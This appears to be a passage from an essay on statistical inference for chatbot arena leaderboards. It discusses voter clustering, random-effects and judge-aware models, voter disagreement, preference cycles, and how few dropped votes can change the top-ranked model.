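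The cluster-robust formula can also fail when there are few voters. If each of the four voters had chosen A three times out of five, each voter's residuals would have added up to zero, and the cluster-robust standard error would have been zero. The sum for any one voter is a very poor guide to how much voters vary, so the method relies on averaging over many voters. Its accuracy therefore depends on the number of voters and hardly at all on the number of votes. Cameron and Miller say there is no clear definition of too few clusters (here, voters), but they put the limit somewhere between 20 and 50 when the clusters are of similar size, and higher when they are not.

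With too few voters, the intervals tend to be too narrow. Some software compensates by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. For four voters that number is 3.18, which widens the interval in the example from 259 points on either side to 420.

Even with many voters, cluster-robust intervals can mislead if one voter dominates. Suppose one person casts 500 votes on models A and B and picks A 400 times, while 100 other people cast one vote each and split 50 to 50. The fit gives A a 75% chance of winning and a lead of 191 points. The plain standard error is 16 points and the cluster-robust one is 40. Neither interval comes close to zero, even though the other 100 voters are evenly divided.

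The formula fails here because the fit has already moved most of the way toward the heavy voter. This person chose A 150 more times than expected at the other voters' 50% rate, but only 25 more times than expected at the fitted 75% rate. Because the formula squares the smaller excess, it makes the heavy voter's contribution to the variance 36 times too small.

The bootstrap and the jackknife both estimate the standard error of A's lead, but the bootstrap gives about 100 points and the jackknife about 190. The heavy voter is missing from 37% of the bootstrap resamples, and in those A's lead is close to zero. In nearly all the others, the lead is around 190 points or more. Because the leads form two separate clusters rather than a bell curve, no multiple of a standard error describes them well.

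In their lecture slides *Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2022) warned that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. As an easy precaution, an arena can refit the leaderboard without its most active voters. If a model's score moves by much more than its standard error, the interval isn't trustworthy, whichever method produced it.

### CoArena's rule

In their September 2026 design for CoArena, an arena for computer-using agents, Kovuru and Jannu specify cluster-robust intervals that group votes by voter. They expect a small number of people to cast most of the votes in a young arena, with many of them judging the results of tasks they submitted themselves. CoArena would publish no interval unless there were more voters than parameters in the fit, because they think the interval would otherwise be misleadingly narrow. Their 211-vote example would get no interval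 if only three people had cast all the votes.

Withholding an interval is better than publishing a bad one, but the number of parameters is an odd threshold for doing so. The threshold comes from matrix algebra. The voters' sums U_g add up to zero at the fitted scores, so G voters supply at most G - 1 independent pieces of information about the variance. With more parameters than that, some combinations of scores have an estimated variance of exactly zero, which rules out testing all the scores at once. Cameron and Miller say that inference about a single coefficient is still fine, and one model's lead over a reference model is a single coefficient.

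The rule is therefore stricter than necessary for a site with 400 models and 300 equally active voters. It is too lenient for a site with five models, because it would allow an interval to be published with only six voters, far below the 20 to 50 that Cameron and Miller have in mind. It also doesn't protect against one person casting a large share of a model's votes. Setting a minimum number of voters for each model and limiting that share would probably work better.

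Kovuru and Jannu aren't entirely consistent about the rule either. They write in the text that CoArena publishes clustered intervals, but in their step-by-step algorithm, clustering is an optional replacement for the ordinary estimate, which stays in place if there are too few voters.

CoArena shows that an arena can build clustering into its method from the start. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured in a running arena, so it can't show how much difference clustering makes. Kovuru and Jannu also accept that wider intervals don't make a small group of voters representative. If 30 enthusiasts cast most of the votes, the scores still reflect their preferences.

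They cite Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, for the general principle that error bars should account for dependence in the data. The same principle can lead to clusters other than voters. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clusters by prompt in a Bradley-Terry fit where AI systems do the judging.

### An old problem in paired comparisons

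Psychologists and market researchers faced this problem long before chatbot leaderboards existed, because their studies often asked each person to compare many pairs. Böckenholt and Dillon (1997), in *Modeling Within-Subject Dependencies in Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, traced the dependence among a person's answers to that person evaluating the same options repeatedly in different pairs. Someone who thinks highly of A when comparing it with B will probably also do so when comparing it with C.

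In 2001, 266 students in Vienna, most of them in their first year, compared the leaders of Austria's four parliamentary parties, two at a time. For each pair, they said which leader was more competent on social issues and which on economic issues. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues fitted two models to these answers in *Modelling Dependency in Multivariate Paired Comparisons* (2006). The first treated all the answers as independent. The second allowed a student's answers to be correlated if they involved the same leader, or if they were the social and economic verdicts on the same pair. The second model extended a method for single questions from Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser's *Modelling dependencies in paired comparison data* (2002).

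Allowing for dependence between a student's answers took 30 extra parameters. Useless parameters would have improved the usual measure of fit by about 30, but these improved it by 813. Students were consistent about the leaders they liked. Those who chose the Social Democrat over the Green leader had 3.6 times the odds of also choosing the Social Democrat over the Freedom Party leader, compared with those who chose the Green leader, with all other answers held equal.

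The ranking on economic competence also changed. The model that assumed independence put the Green leader just ahead of the Conservative, with strengths of 0.37 and 0.35. With dependence included, the Conservative led by 0.38 to 0.24. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence may bias the estimates.

That conclusion is probably too strong for a leaderboard. The strengths in the second fit describe a choice between two leaders with the student's other answers held fixed, whereas a leaderboard summarizes average votes. For that purpose, the independent fit still matches every leader's total number of wins, and it had already left the top two in a statistical tie. The study is good evidence that one person's answers are correlated, but it doesn't show that this correlation makes an arena's scores wrong.

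A second survey from the same university is closer to the arena's problem. It asked 303 students to compare six European universities where they might spend a semester. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes the results with and without dependence between answers from the same student. It uses the Thurstone model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model but has a slightly different S-shaped curve. In one version of the fit, students' liking for Barcelona and for Milan had a correlation of 0.72.

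The universities ranked in the same order in both fits, but their leads were less certain in the second. London's lead over Stockholm, the least popular choice, fell from 23 standard errors to 15, and St. Gallen's fell from 8 to fewer than 5. The comparison is rough because Cattelan had to impose constraints to make the second fit solvable, and its standard errors depend partly on them. Still, a stable order with wider error bars is what one would expect under the clustering argument.

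The standard errors in Cattelan's second fit are also effectively cluster-robust, though they are not called that. The calculation adds up the pulls from each student's answers, multiplies each sum by itself, and totals the results across students. The justification is also the same, namely that different students' answers are independent.

Unlike an arena, these older studies had a handful of options, and usually every participant judged every pair. Dittrich and colleagues could therefore assume that two answers by one person were unrelated if the pairs had no option in common. On an arena, a voter's taste for short answers can link a vote on A and B with a vote on C and D, if A and C are the terse ones. Clustering by voter allows for this correlation too, whatever its source.

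### Giving each voter their own scores

Clustering leaves the fit alone and repairs the interval afterwards. The alternative is to put each voter's tastes into the fit. Böckenholt's *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001) does this by adding a personal deviation to every score, so that the score of model i for voter v is

s_vi = s_i + U_vi

The random effect U_vi measures how much more or less this voter likes this model than the average voter does. The voter's chance of choosing one model over another follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the personal scores. If a voter's deviation is -0.5 for a long-winded model and 0 for an equally strong rival, the long-winded model's chance drops from 50% to 38% in every vote this voter casts on the pair. A voter's votes are independent once the deviations are known, but they are correlated in the data because they share those deviations.

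The model assumes that each voter's deviations come from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero, so the fit estimates their variances and correlations instead of estimating every deviation freely. An earlier model by Lancaster and Quade (1983) let the win probabilities themselves vary between people. As Cattelan points out, it allowed for correlation only when one person judged the same pair more than once, so it would miss most of the repetition on an arena. *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments* (Böckenholt, 2001) also allowed for undecided answers, which an arena with many ties would need.

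Random effects require several assumptions that clustering doesn't. The Bradley-Terry formula has to hold for each individual voter, the deviations have to follow a bell curve, and the fit has to include the right correlations between them. The usual version also assumes that tastes are unrelated to how often people vote, which is false if fans of one company vote more than everyone else. A cluster-robust interval remains valid even when these assumptions fail, provided there are many independent voters and no single voter dominates the data. Both methods assume that the site can recognize a returning voter, so they would treat someone with two accounts as two people.

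If its assumptions hold, a random-effects fit uses the votes more efficiently, because it gives less weight to a person's hundredth vote than to their first. Cameron and Miller cite an upper limit on this gain for ordinary linear regression. With a correlation of 0.05 and at most 20 observations per cluster, ignoring the correlation in the fit loses at most 12% of the available precision, measured by variance. With a correlation of 0.2 and up to 100 observations per cluster, it could lose as much as 86%. An arena would therefore gain little if most people vote only a few times, but might gain a lot if it depends on heavy voters.

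A random-effects model also changes what the scores mean. Suppose half the voters have a personal gap of 2 between models A and B, and the other half have a gap of 0. The average gap is 1, so the random-effects score gives A a lead of 174 Elo points, which describes a voter with average tastes. A standard Bradley-Terry fit describes the average vote instead. A wins 88% of the votes in one group and 50% in the other, or 69% overall, which the standard fit turns into a lead of 139 points. Switching an arena from the standard fit to random effects would therefore widen the gaps between models even if voters' preferences stayed the same.

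Grouping votes by voter also makes the computation harder. For Cattelan's six universities, calculating the full likelihood meant evaluating 303 integrals, one per student, in either 5 or 15 dimensions, so Cattelan used a simpler approximation that considers two answers at a time. An unrestricted table of variances and covariances for 427 models would have 91,378 different entries, and most voters have judged only a few of those models. An arena would have to simplify, for example by letting voters differ only in their taste for length and formatting. The theory is also unfinished. In their 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues leave out differences between the people doing the comparing because many of the statistical foundations "remain largely open".

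If a large arena only needs error bars, clustering is a better choice than a random-effects model. It needs one extra column of data, makes fewer assumptions, and keeps the scores that visitors already know. Clustering can also be used with a random-effects model. Cameron and Miller recommend cluster-robust standard errors even after fitting a model of the correlation, in case that model is wrong.

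Clustering allows for differences between voters but can't describe them. Tsai and Böckenholt point out in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that paired comparisons contain information about how individuals differ in their judgments, as well as about the average standing of the items. A cluster-robust interval might be wide because a few people have unusual tastes or because two large groups want opposite things, and its width doesn't show which.

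## The case that voters differ too much for one ranking

An interval can be narrow and correct and still surround a number that describes nobody. Suppose 60% of an arena's voters pick model A over model B with probability 0.6, and the other 40% pick A with probability 0.3. If everyone votes equally often, A's share of the votes is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

and B leads by 14 Elo points. If the first group grows to 70% of the voters, A wins 51% of the votes and leads by 7 points, although nobody has changed their mind and neither model has changed.

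More votes narrow the interval but don't remove the disagreement between groups. With 40,000 votes on this pair from different people, the 95% interval extends only 3.4 points to either side. An arena with the 60/40 mix would report a clear lead for B, one with the 70/30 mix would report a clear lead for A, and each result would be correct for that arena's visitors as a whole. Yet B's 14-point lead in the 60/40 mix matches neither group's preferences, since A is 70 points better for the first group and B is 147 points better for the second.

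The two groups in this example disagree strongly, but much milder disagreement can change the order near the top of a leaderboard. When the mix of voters shifts, A's overall win rate changes by the difference between its win rates in the two groups, multiplied by the share of voters that shifts. If A wins 55% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other, moving a tenth of all voters from one group to the other changes its overall win rate by one percentage point. That is about 7 Elo points, the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

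### Counting votes or counting people

The usual fit counts every vote equally, so a person with 100 votes has 100 times the influence of a person with one. An arena could instead count every person equally by giving each vote a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of votes that its voter has cast. The two fits have different target scores:

vote-weighted target = the scores that minimize the average loss per vote

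person-weighted target = the scores that minimize the average, over people, of each person's average loss

Here "loss" is the negative log-likelihood of a vote. The targets are the same if how often people vote is unrelated to what they like. If fans of one model vote more, the targets differ. In the 60/40 example, A loses when each person counts equally. But if each voter in the first group votes twice as often as each voter in the second, the first group casts 75% of the votes and A leads by 17 points. A would tie if each voter in the first group cast four votes for every three cast by each voter in the second. Clustering by voter doesn't fix this, because it only widens the interval around the vote-weighted score.

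Counting people equally also leaves a choice between giving each person one ballot and pooling all their votes. In the example, 60% of people lean toward A, so A would win with one ballot per person. But A wins only 48% of the pooled votes, because the minority prefers B more strongly.

Weighting every vote equally makes sense if frequent voters resemble the people who will use the models most, while weighting every person equally makes sense if the leaderboard is supposed to describe the site's visitors. Weighting people equally can make the ranking less precise, however. If 1,000 people vote once and ten people vote 100 times each, their 2,000 votes give only about as much precision as 1,020 equally weighted votes, assuming independence. It would also give people more reason to create fake accounts, since each new account would count as much as any other voter.

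Outsiders usually can't calculate the person-weighted scores. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes from a public Arena release that doesn't identify voters, so they had to treat each vote as if it came from a different user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an older release that does identify voters and found that only 115 of 13,383 had cast at least 25 votes. Those 115 people submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, and one submitted 380.

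### Freedman's objection

B's 14-point lead fits David Freedman's warning in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006) that a robust standard error can be accurate for an estimate that means little. He adds that robust standard errors are unlikely to help much when the formula is nearly correct, because the ordinary ones are then nearly correct too.

Arena can reasonably answer that an average over its users is meaningful even if no single user agrees with it, just as an election result is. A company choosing one chatbot for a similar group of users would want to know which model that group picks more often.

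This answer doesn't help a reader whose needs differ from the crowd's, or a company whose customers' needs do. Arena's voters also chose to visit the site, rather than being sampled from a population defined in advance. Freedman's objection therefore doesn't invalidate the interval, but it limits the decisions the interval can inform.

The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017) that he prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly when they matter to the question, which makes robust standard errors unnecessary. For an arena, that means modeling how voters differ.

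### How different are real voters?

Gârbacea and colleagues calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 frequent voters and compared it with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo updates and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry fits, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

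The data can't support a conclusion that strong. With 59 votes spread over 20 models, a voter sees each model about six times. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, even a voter with perfectly average tastes would typically get a personal ranking that correlated at less than 0.6 with the overall one, by chance alone. Some of the 115 voters had only 25 votes, so their rankings would be even noisier. Gârbacea and colleagues tested the correlations against zero, but comparing them with results from simulated voters who all shared the same tastes would have been more useful.

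The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is even harder to take at face value, because the same votes gave an Elo correlation of 0.43. If individual tastes were unrelated to the overall order, both correlations should have been near zero. More likely, the Bradley-Terry fits failed because, with so few votes, some models win or lose every comparison.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted people's rankings from the topics and style of their prompts. For the Elo rankings, this reduced the prediction error by 35% compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. That would be better evidence of stable differences, but they tested the predictor on only 18 voters and had chosen its design based on how well it performed on those same 18.

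Moondra and colleagues looked for differences between languages instead of individuals. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, dropped to last of 52 in a ranking based on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Models quite plausibly differ in how well they write Arabic, but some language groups had as few as 50 votes, and rankings fitted to so few votes are unstable. Scores within language groups were up to 100 times as spread out as in the overall ranking, which looks more like a sign of unstable estimates than of strong agreement among voters.

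Two of their other statistics don't show that voters disagree. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same pair went the other way. A single crowd that prefers one model 64% of the time would produce the same figure, since in every 100 votes, the 36 against that model cancel 36 of the 64 for it. They also found five rankings that together "cover" 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A set of rankings covers a vote if any of them gave the winner a high enough probability. By that standard, any ranking with large enough gaps between the models' scores, together with its reverse, would cover every decisive vote.

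So there is good reason to think voters differ, but these studies don't reveal by how much.

### Voters who differ in how sharply they choose

Random effects allow every voter a separate taste for every model. Some simpler methods give each voter just one extra number. In Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013 for crowdsourced work, that number is h, the chance that the voter reports their choice honestly:

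P(voter picks i over j) = h p + (1 - h)(1 - p)

Here p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. At h = 0.5 the vote is as random as a coin toss, and at h = 0 the voter always reports the opposite of their choice.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that this doesn't suit AI judges, meaning language models that do the voting. AI judges rarely sabotage a ranking, but some of them are worse at noticing small differences in quality. In the judge-aware version, judge k has a sensitivity g_k that multiplies the score gap:

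P(judge k picks i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(-g_k (s_i - s_j)))

When two models are 100 Elo points apart, a judge with sensitivity 1 picks the better one 64% of the time, compared with 76% for a judge with sensitivity 2 and 57% for one with sensitivity 0.5. Doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities would leave every prediction unchanged, so the method fixes the geometric mean of the sensitivities at 1. The fit gives less weight to judges whose choices look random.

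Xu and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena conversations with ten AI judges. The plain Bradley-Terry fit ranked GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models, while the judge-aware fit ranked it first. The judge-aware ranking also agreed more closely with the ranking from human votes, with a correlation of 0.996 instead of 0.970. But the intervals of the top three models overlap almost completely, so GPT-4's first place is by itself only weak evidence that it is better than the other two.

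A low fitted sensitivity can also result from position bias. Liu and colleagues showed that a judge that favors whichever answer appears first will seem insensitive to quality if the fit ignores position. If the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its fitted sensitivity drops to about 36% of the true value, even if every pair appears in both orders equally often. The same could happen to a person who tends to click on the left.

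Sensitivity doesn't solve the problem in the two-group example, however. Because every sensitivity is positive, the method assumes that all judges rank the models in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favor the better one. If one group prefers A and the other prefers B, the fit has to treat one group's preference as noise. With one sensitivity per group and the 60/40 mix, the best fit puts B ahead and treats the majority's votes as random, because the majority's preference is weaker and ignoring it lowers the likelihood less. The best fit would still put B ahead with the 70/30 mix, even though A wins most of the votes there. Applied to people, a method meant to discount careless voters could instead discount those with moderate tastes.

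There is also a practical obstacle. Estimating someone's sensitivity takes many votes from that person, and few arena voters cast that many.

### When more votes make coverage worse

Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which judges differed in sensitivity. They tried four combinations of model and judge counts, from 10 models and 5 judges to 100 models and 20 judges, with various numbers of votes. For each setting they generated 500 datasets, fitted both the judge-aware and plain Bradley-Terry models, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true scores. Coverage stayed close to 95% for the judge-aware intervals. It was too low for the plain intervals and fell further as the number of votes grew, because the plain fit approaches the wrong values and its intervals narrow around them.

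This result is a warning about the intervals, but it doesn't show that the ranking was wrong. Suppose half the judges have sensitivity 2 and half have 0.5, and one model leads another by 35 points. As votes accumulate, the plain fit approaches a lead of about 43 points, because it describes the average vote rather than a judge with sensitivity 1. The true lead then falls outside the interval, but the order is correct. The same applies to the full simulation, which drew judges and pairs uniformly, so a model with a higher true score still won more votes on average. The plain intervals missed the judge-aware scores, but Arena's intervals are designed to cover a different target.

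Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar result with real conversations. Three AI judges scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, using five wordings of the instructions. Ordinary 95% intervals based on a single combination of judge and wording contained the average over all 15 combinations reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Messing's alternative intervals, which include the variation between judges and wordings, contained it at least 95% of the time.

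The voters in both studies were AI judges or simulated ones, so the figures don't estimate how badly Arena's intervals do with people. The arithmetic behind Messing's result does carry over:

variance = (variation between voters)/(number of voters) + (variation within voters)/(number of votes)

This version assumes that everyone votes equally often. Extra votes from the same people shrink only the second term. Messing's ordinary interval came from a single judge with a single set of instructions, so the first term never shrank. This is a much smaller problem for an arena with 90,000 voters than for a new leaderboard with 30. But if a reader wants to know what some other population would prefer, Arena's whole crowd is like Messing's single judge, because more votes from that crowd won't remove the difference between the two populations.

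### Making room for minorities

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a single leaderboard but making sure its top places include something for every large group of voters.

The argument starts by comparing two populations of people who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten smaller groups with more varied tastes. Each pair of models has the same win rate in one population as in the other, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a down to f in both. Everyone in the second population has a favorite among the top three, but for 40% of the first, the top three are the models they like least.

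We can distinguish these populations using several votes from the same person, but not using the win rates. In the first population, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

The rule that Haghtalab and colleagues adopt is called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set,

share of voters who prefer that model to all k in the set ≤ 1/k

A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k. In the first population, 40% of voters prefer f to all of a, b and c. This is more than a third, so the top three fail the condition, and f has to move up for the ranking to be locally stable.

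To find such a set from sparse votes, the algorithm chooses a batch of models that suits many voters, sets those voters aside, and chooses a batch about half as large for the remaining voters. It repeats this until it has k models. With high probability, the share of voters who prefer any one outside model to the whole set is then at most about 16/k. A second procedure joins sets of increasing size into a full ranking, which loosens the bound by a factor of at least 4.

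These guarantees are of little use for an ordinary leaderboard. With ten models, the bound for a single set, 16/k, is 160%, which rules out nothing because a share of voters can't exceed 100%. That bound becomes informative only above 16 models, and the bound for a ranking only above 64. The guarantees are interesting in theory because they don't depend on how voters' tastes vary, but the practical case needs experimental evidence.

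The experiments are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters based on an Arena release, using the top 20 models and the 20 largest categories of prompts. Each category had a typical ranking, and individual voters' rankings varied around it. With the least variation, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five models. With more variation, it did so only for the top five, and with the most, it didn't do so at all. Both of the proposed ranking methods were stable at every level of variation, and the one with weaker guarantees did slightly better.

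Still, these groups were categories of prompts, not groups of people, and the same person may ask for both code and poems. The method also assumes that a voter always gives the same verdict on the same two models. It requires the site to choose each pair based on the person's earlier votes, so it can't run on the votes Arena already has.

A locally stable list can put f third because 40% of people love it, even if f doesn't beat the model in fourth place. Such a list is useful for someone who plans to try three models, but it would confuse anyone who reads it as an order of quality.

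### Preferences that run in circles

Disagreement between voters can also leave the group without a consistent ranking. Suppose one person ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that some group preferences can't be reproduced by giving each option a single score.

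The Bradley-Terry formula can fail even when the votes contain no cycle. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter, because the log-odds of A beating C must exactly equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. A cycle violates both conditions, but a crowd's votes can also violate both and still produce a clear order.

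To test three models, add the log-odds around the triangle:

L = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A)

For three models A, B and C, L is the sum of the log odds, estimated from the votes, that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, L differs from zero only by chance. If the votes are independent, its variance is the sum of 1/(n p(1-p)) over the three pairs, where n is the number of votes on a pair and p is the win rate. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of votes, L reaches the usual 5% significance threshold with 33 votes per pair. At 52%, it takes about 800. Both numbers would be higher with repeat voters, because their votes are not independent.

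A nonzero L shows that the formula fails, but it doesn't establish a cycle. That requires all three win rates to be convincingly above one half, which takes about 1,700 votes per pair when the rates are 52%. Chance also produces many false cycles. If three models are equally good, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites research in which AI judges' preferences were more often cyclic among items of similar quality, but some of that pattern would appear even if the judges were guessing. With 427 models, there are nearly 13 million sets of three, so testing each set separately would produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

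Testing all the votes together is better. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) calculates scores from one part of the data and adds them as extra predictors to a Bradley-Terry regression on the rest. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, these scores can improve the fit only by chance. The study applied this test, with a variant for chatbot votes, to eight real datasets and found that the model often fails. But the test doesn't distinguish cycles from other failures, such as strengths that change over time.

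*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a more specific test, which measures how far win rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity and compares that shortfall with what a single order would produce. The test does not assume the Bradley-Terry curve. The single order failed in nearly every case, but the preferences came from language models, not people. An arena could run the same test on human votes if it accounted for repeated votes by the same person.

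The evidence suggests that cycles aren't a major problem for Arena. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that methods designed to capture circular preferences barely improve predictions of new Arena votes. The one-score formula still fails, because the same score gap can correspond to different odds depending on how similar the two models' answers are.

Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. People who like one model usually like closely related models too, so voters mostly agree on the gap between two such models. They disagree more about the gap between very different models, and averaging over that disagreement pulls the win rate toward 50%. Arena's data can't separate this explanation from a direct effect of similar answers. In either case, a change of scale affects how often the higher-scoring model wins, but not which model the crowd prefers.

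## The case that top places rest on a handful of votes

A ranking can look fragile even if the mix of voters never changes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place. In a Chatbot Arena release with 57,477 votes on 64 models, removing just two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4, labeled 0125 and 1106, swap places at the top.

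### Finding the votes

Testing every pair of votes would mean refitting the scores about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues avoided this with a method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed for economics. It estimates every vote's effect from a single fit:

a_t = (y_t - p_t) c' H^-1 x_t

The residual y_t - p_t, the matrix H and the row x_t are the same as in the sandwich formula. The row c' has +1 for the leader, -1 for the runner-up and 0 for every other model, so a_t is roughly how much vote t adds to the leader's lead. a_t is largest for surprising results that involve one of these two models.

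The program sorts the votes by a_t, drops the ones that help the leader most, and refits the scores exactly on the rest. If the order has changed, it stops. To test the top five instead of first place, it compares models inside the top five with models outside, starting with the closest pair. Checking a dataset of about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

The exact refit confirms every reversal that the search finds. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together. Its counts are therefore upper limits on the number of votes needed to cause a reversal.

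| Data | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Share of all votes | Dropped to change the group in first place by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
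| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert voters) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

These are historical data releases, so the results describe old leaderboards and not the current one.

The percentages also exaggerate the fragility. Every vote that the search dropped from the Chatbot Arena data involved at least one of the two models that changed places, and the average model there had about 1,800 votes. Two votes are 0.003% of the whole dataset but 0.1% of an average model's votes. The exaggeration grows as the arena collects more votes. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon had 10,000 votes in November 2026, mostly against models of similar strength. Erasing its 7-point lead would mean dropping about 200 of its wins, which would be only 0.002% of the 9.2 million votes on the site.

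### What two votes are worth

With only two models, the test just measures the winning margin. If A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990, dropping 20 of A's wins produces a tie. But if the models are equally good, chance typically moves the margin by about 100 votes in either direction. A's lead is a fifth of a standard error, and the confidence interval already shows that it could easily be due to chance.

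Removing two votes also changes a model's score very little on a full leaderboard. If a model has 2,000 votes and the average value of p(1-p) is 0.2, where p is its chance of winning a given vote, luck typically puts its number of wins about 20 above or below what its true score predicts. Dropping two losses to weak models that it had a 95% chance of beating improves its record, relative to the prediction, by 1.9 wins. Its score rises by about 0.8 points, compared with a standard error of about 9 points.

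There is also a general limit. If we square the a_t values and add them up, we get the plain sandwich variance of the lead. It follows that dropping m votes can change the lead by at most about

√m × (standard error of the lead)

For two votes, the limit is 1.41 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for a 95% interval to exclude zero. Erasing a statistically clear lead would take at least four votes, and four would be enough only if they accounted for nearly all of the variance. The limit relies on the a_t approximation, which should be very accurate for two votes when both models have thousands of votes. So the two-vote reversal on Chatbot Arena could only have happened between models that were already statistically tied.

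Huang and colleagues also dropped votes at random, which lets us estimate how close the top two versions of GPT-4 were. When they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing that many votes typically shifts the lead by a tenth of a standard error, so the original lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. A lead that small is almost no evidence about which version people preferred. In the other datasets, dropping a random 1% never changed the leader.

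Broderick and colleagues argue that their test measures something a standard error doesn't. The standard error shrinks as votes accumulate, but the share of votes one would have to drop to change the result does not. Suppose A wins 50.4% of a million votes against B. Its lead is eight standard errors, so it is almost certainly not luck, but dropping 8,000 of A's winning votes, 0.8% of the total, would erase it. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than throwing them out.

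That is good advice for anyone whose users differ from an arena's voters, but the score gap already shows much of this. For two closely matched models, the share of their direct votes that would have to be dropped to erase the lead is about the score gap divided by 347. In the example, A leads by just under 3 points, which is reason enough not to expect the same order everywhere.

The test can reveal more in economics, where a single observation can be very large. Broderick and colleagues reanalyzed a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was -4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4 dollars, with a standard error of 3.19. That household accounted for about 70% of the original estimate's variance. A vote's residual is always between -1 and 1, so a single vote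 can't dominate like this unless a model has very few votes.

### Close scores or careless votes?

Two votes decided first place on Chatbot Arena, and in both, the 0125 version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One prompt asked how to package Python code, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 led originally, but dropping these two losses can only help 0125, so it must have been second. When asked to compare the answers, GPT-5.1 preferred GPT-4's both times.

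Tamara Broderick, who worked on both papers, suggested in MIT News' *Study* (2026) that such voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. She may be right, but the search selects for upsets, so it would find odd-looking votes even if everyone had voted carefully. The fit doesn't use the prompt, so dropping any other loss to the same weak model in place of either of those two votes would have had the same effect.

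Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was harder to overturn because it used expert voters and carefully designed questions, but the larger gap between its first and second places is probably more important. They ran the same test on 109,892 professional basketball games, which have no careless voters, and dropping 17 games changed the top team. When they removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, the number of votes they had to drop to change the leader rose from 2 to 38, and to 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place. The voters still came from the same site, but the leader no longer had such a close rival.

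Better prompts and more careful voting could still help separate models of different quality. Huang and colleagues also suggest asking voters how confident they are. None of these measures will produce a stable order between two models that people like equally.

### When one model was clearly first

The last column of the table is a harder test of the published intervals. It uses an interval-based ranking, in which a model shares first place unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, dropping votes added another model to those tied for first. This is weak evidence of fragility, since a small change in the estimates is enough to add a model that was just outside the tie.

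The Webdev Arena result deserves more weight. Based on the intervals, one model was alone in first place, but it lost that status when Huang and colleagues dropped 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total. So even a statistically clear lead can depend on a small share of the votes. No other model necessarily took the lead, however, because losing sole first place only means that the intervals overlapped.

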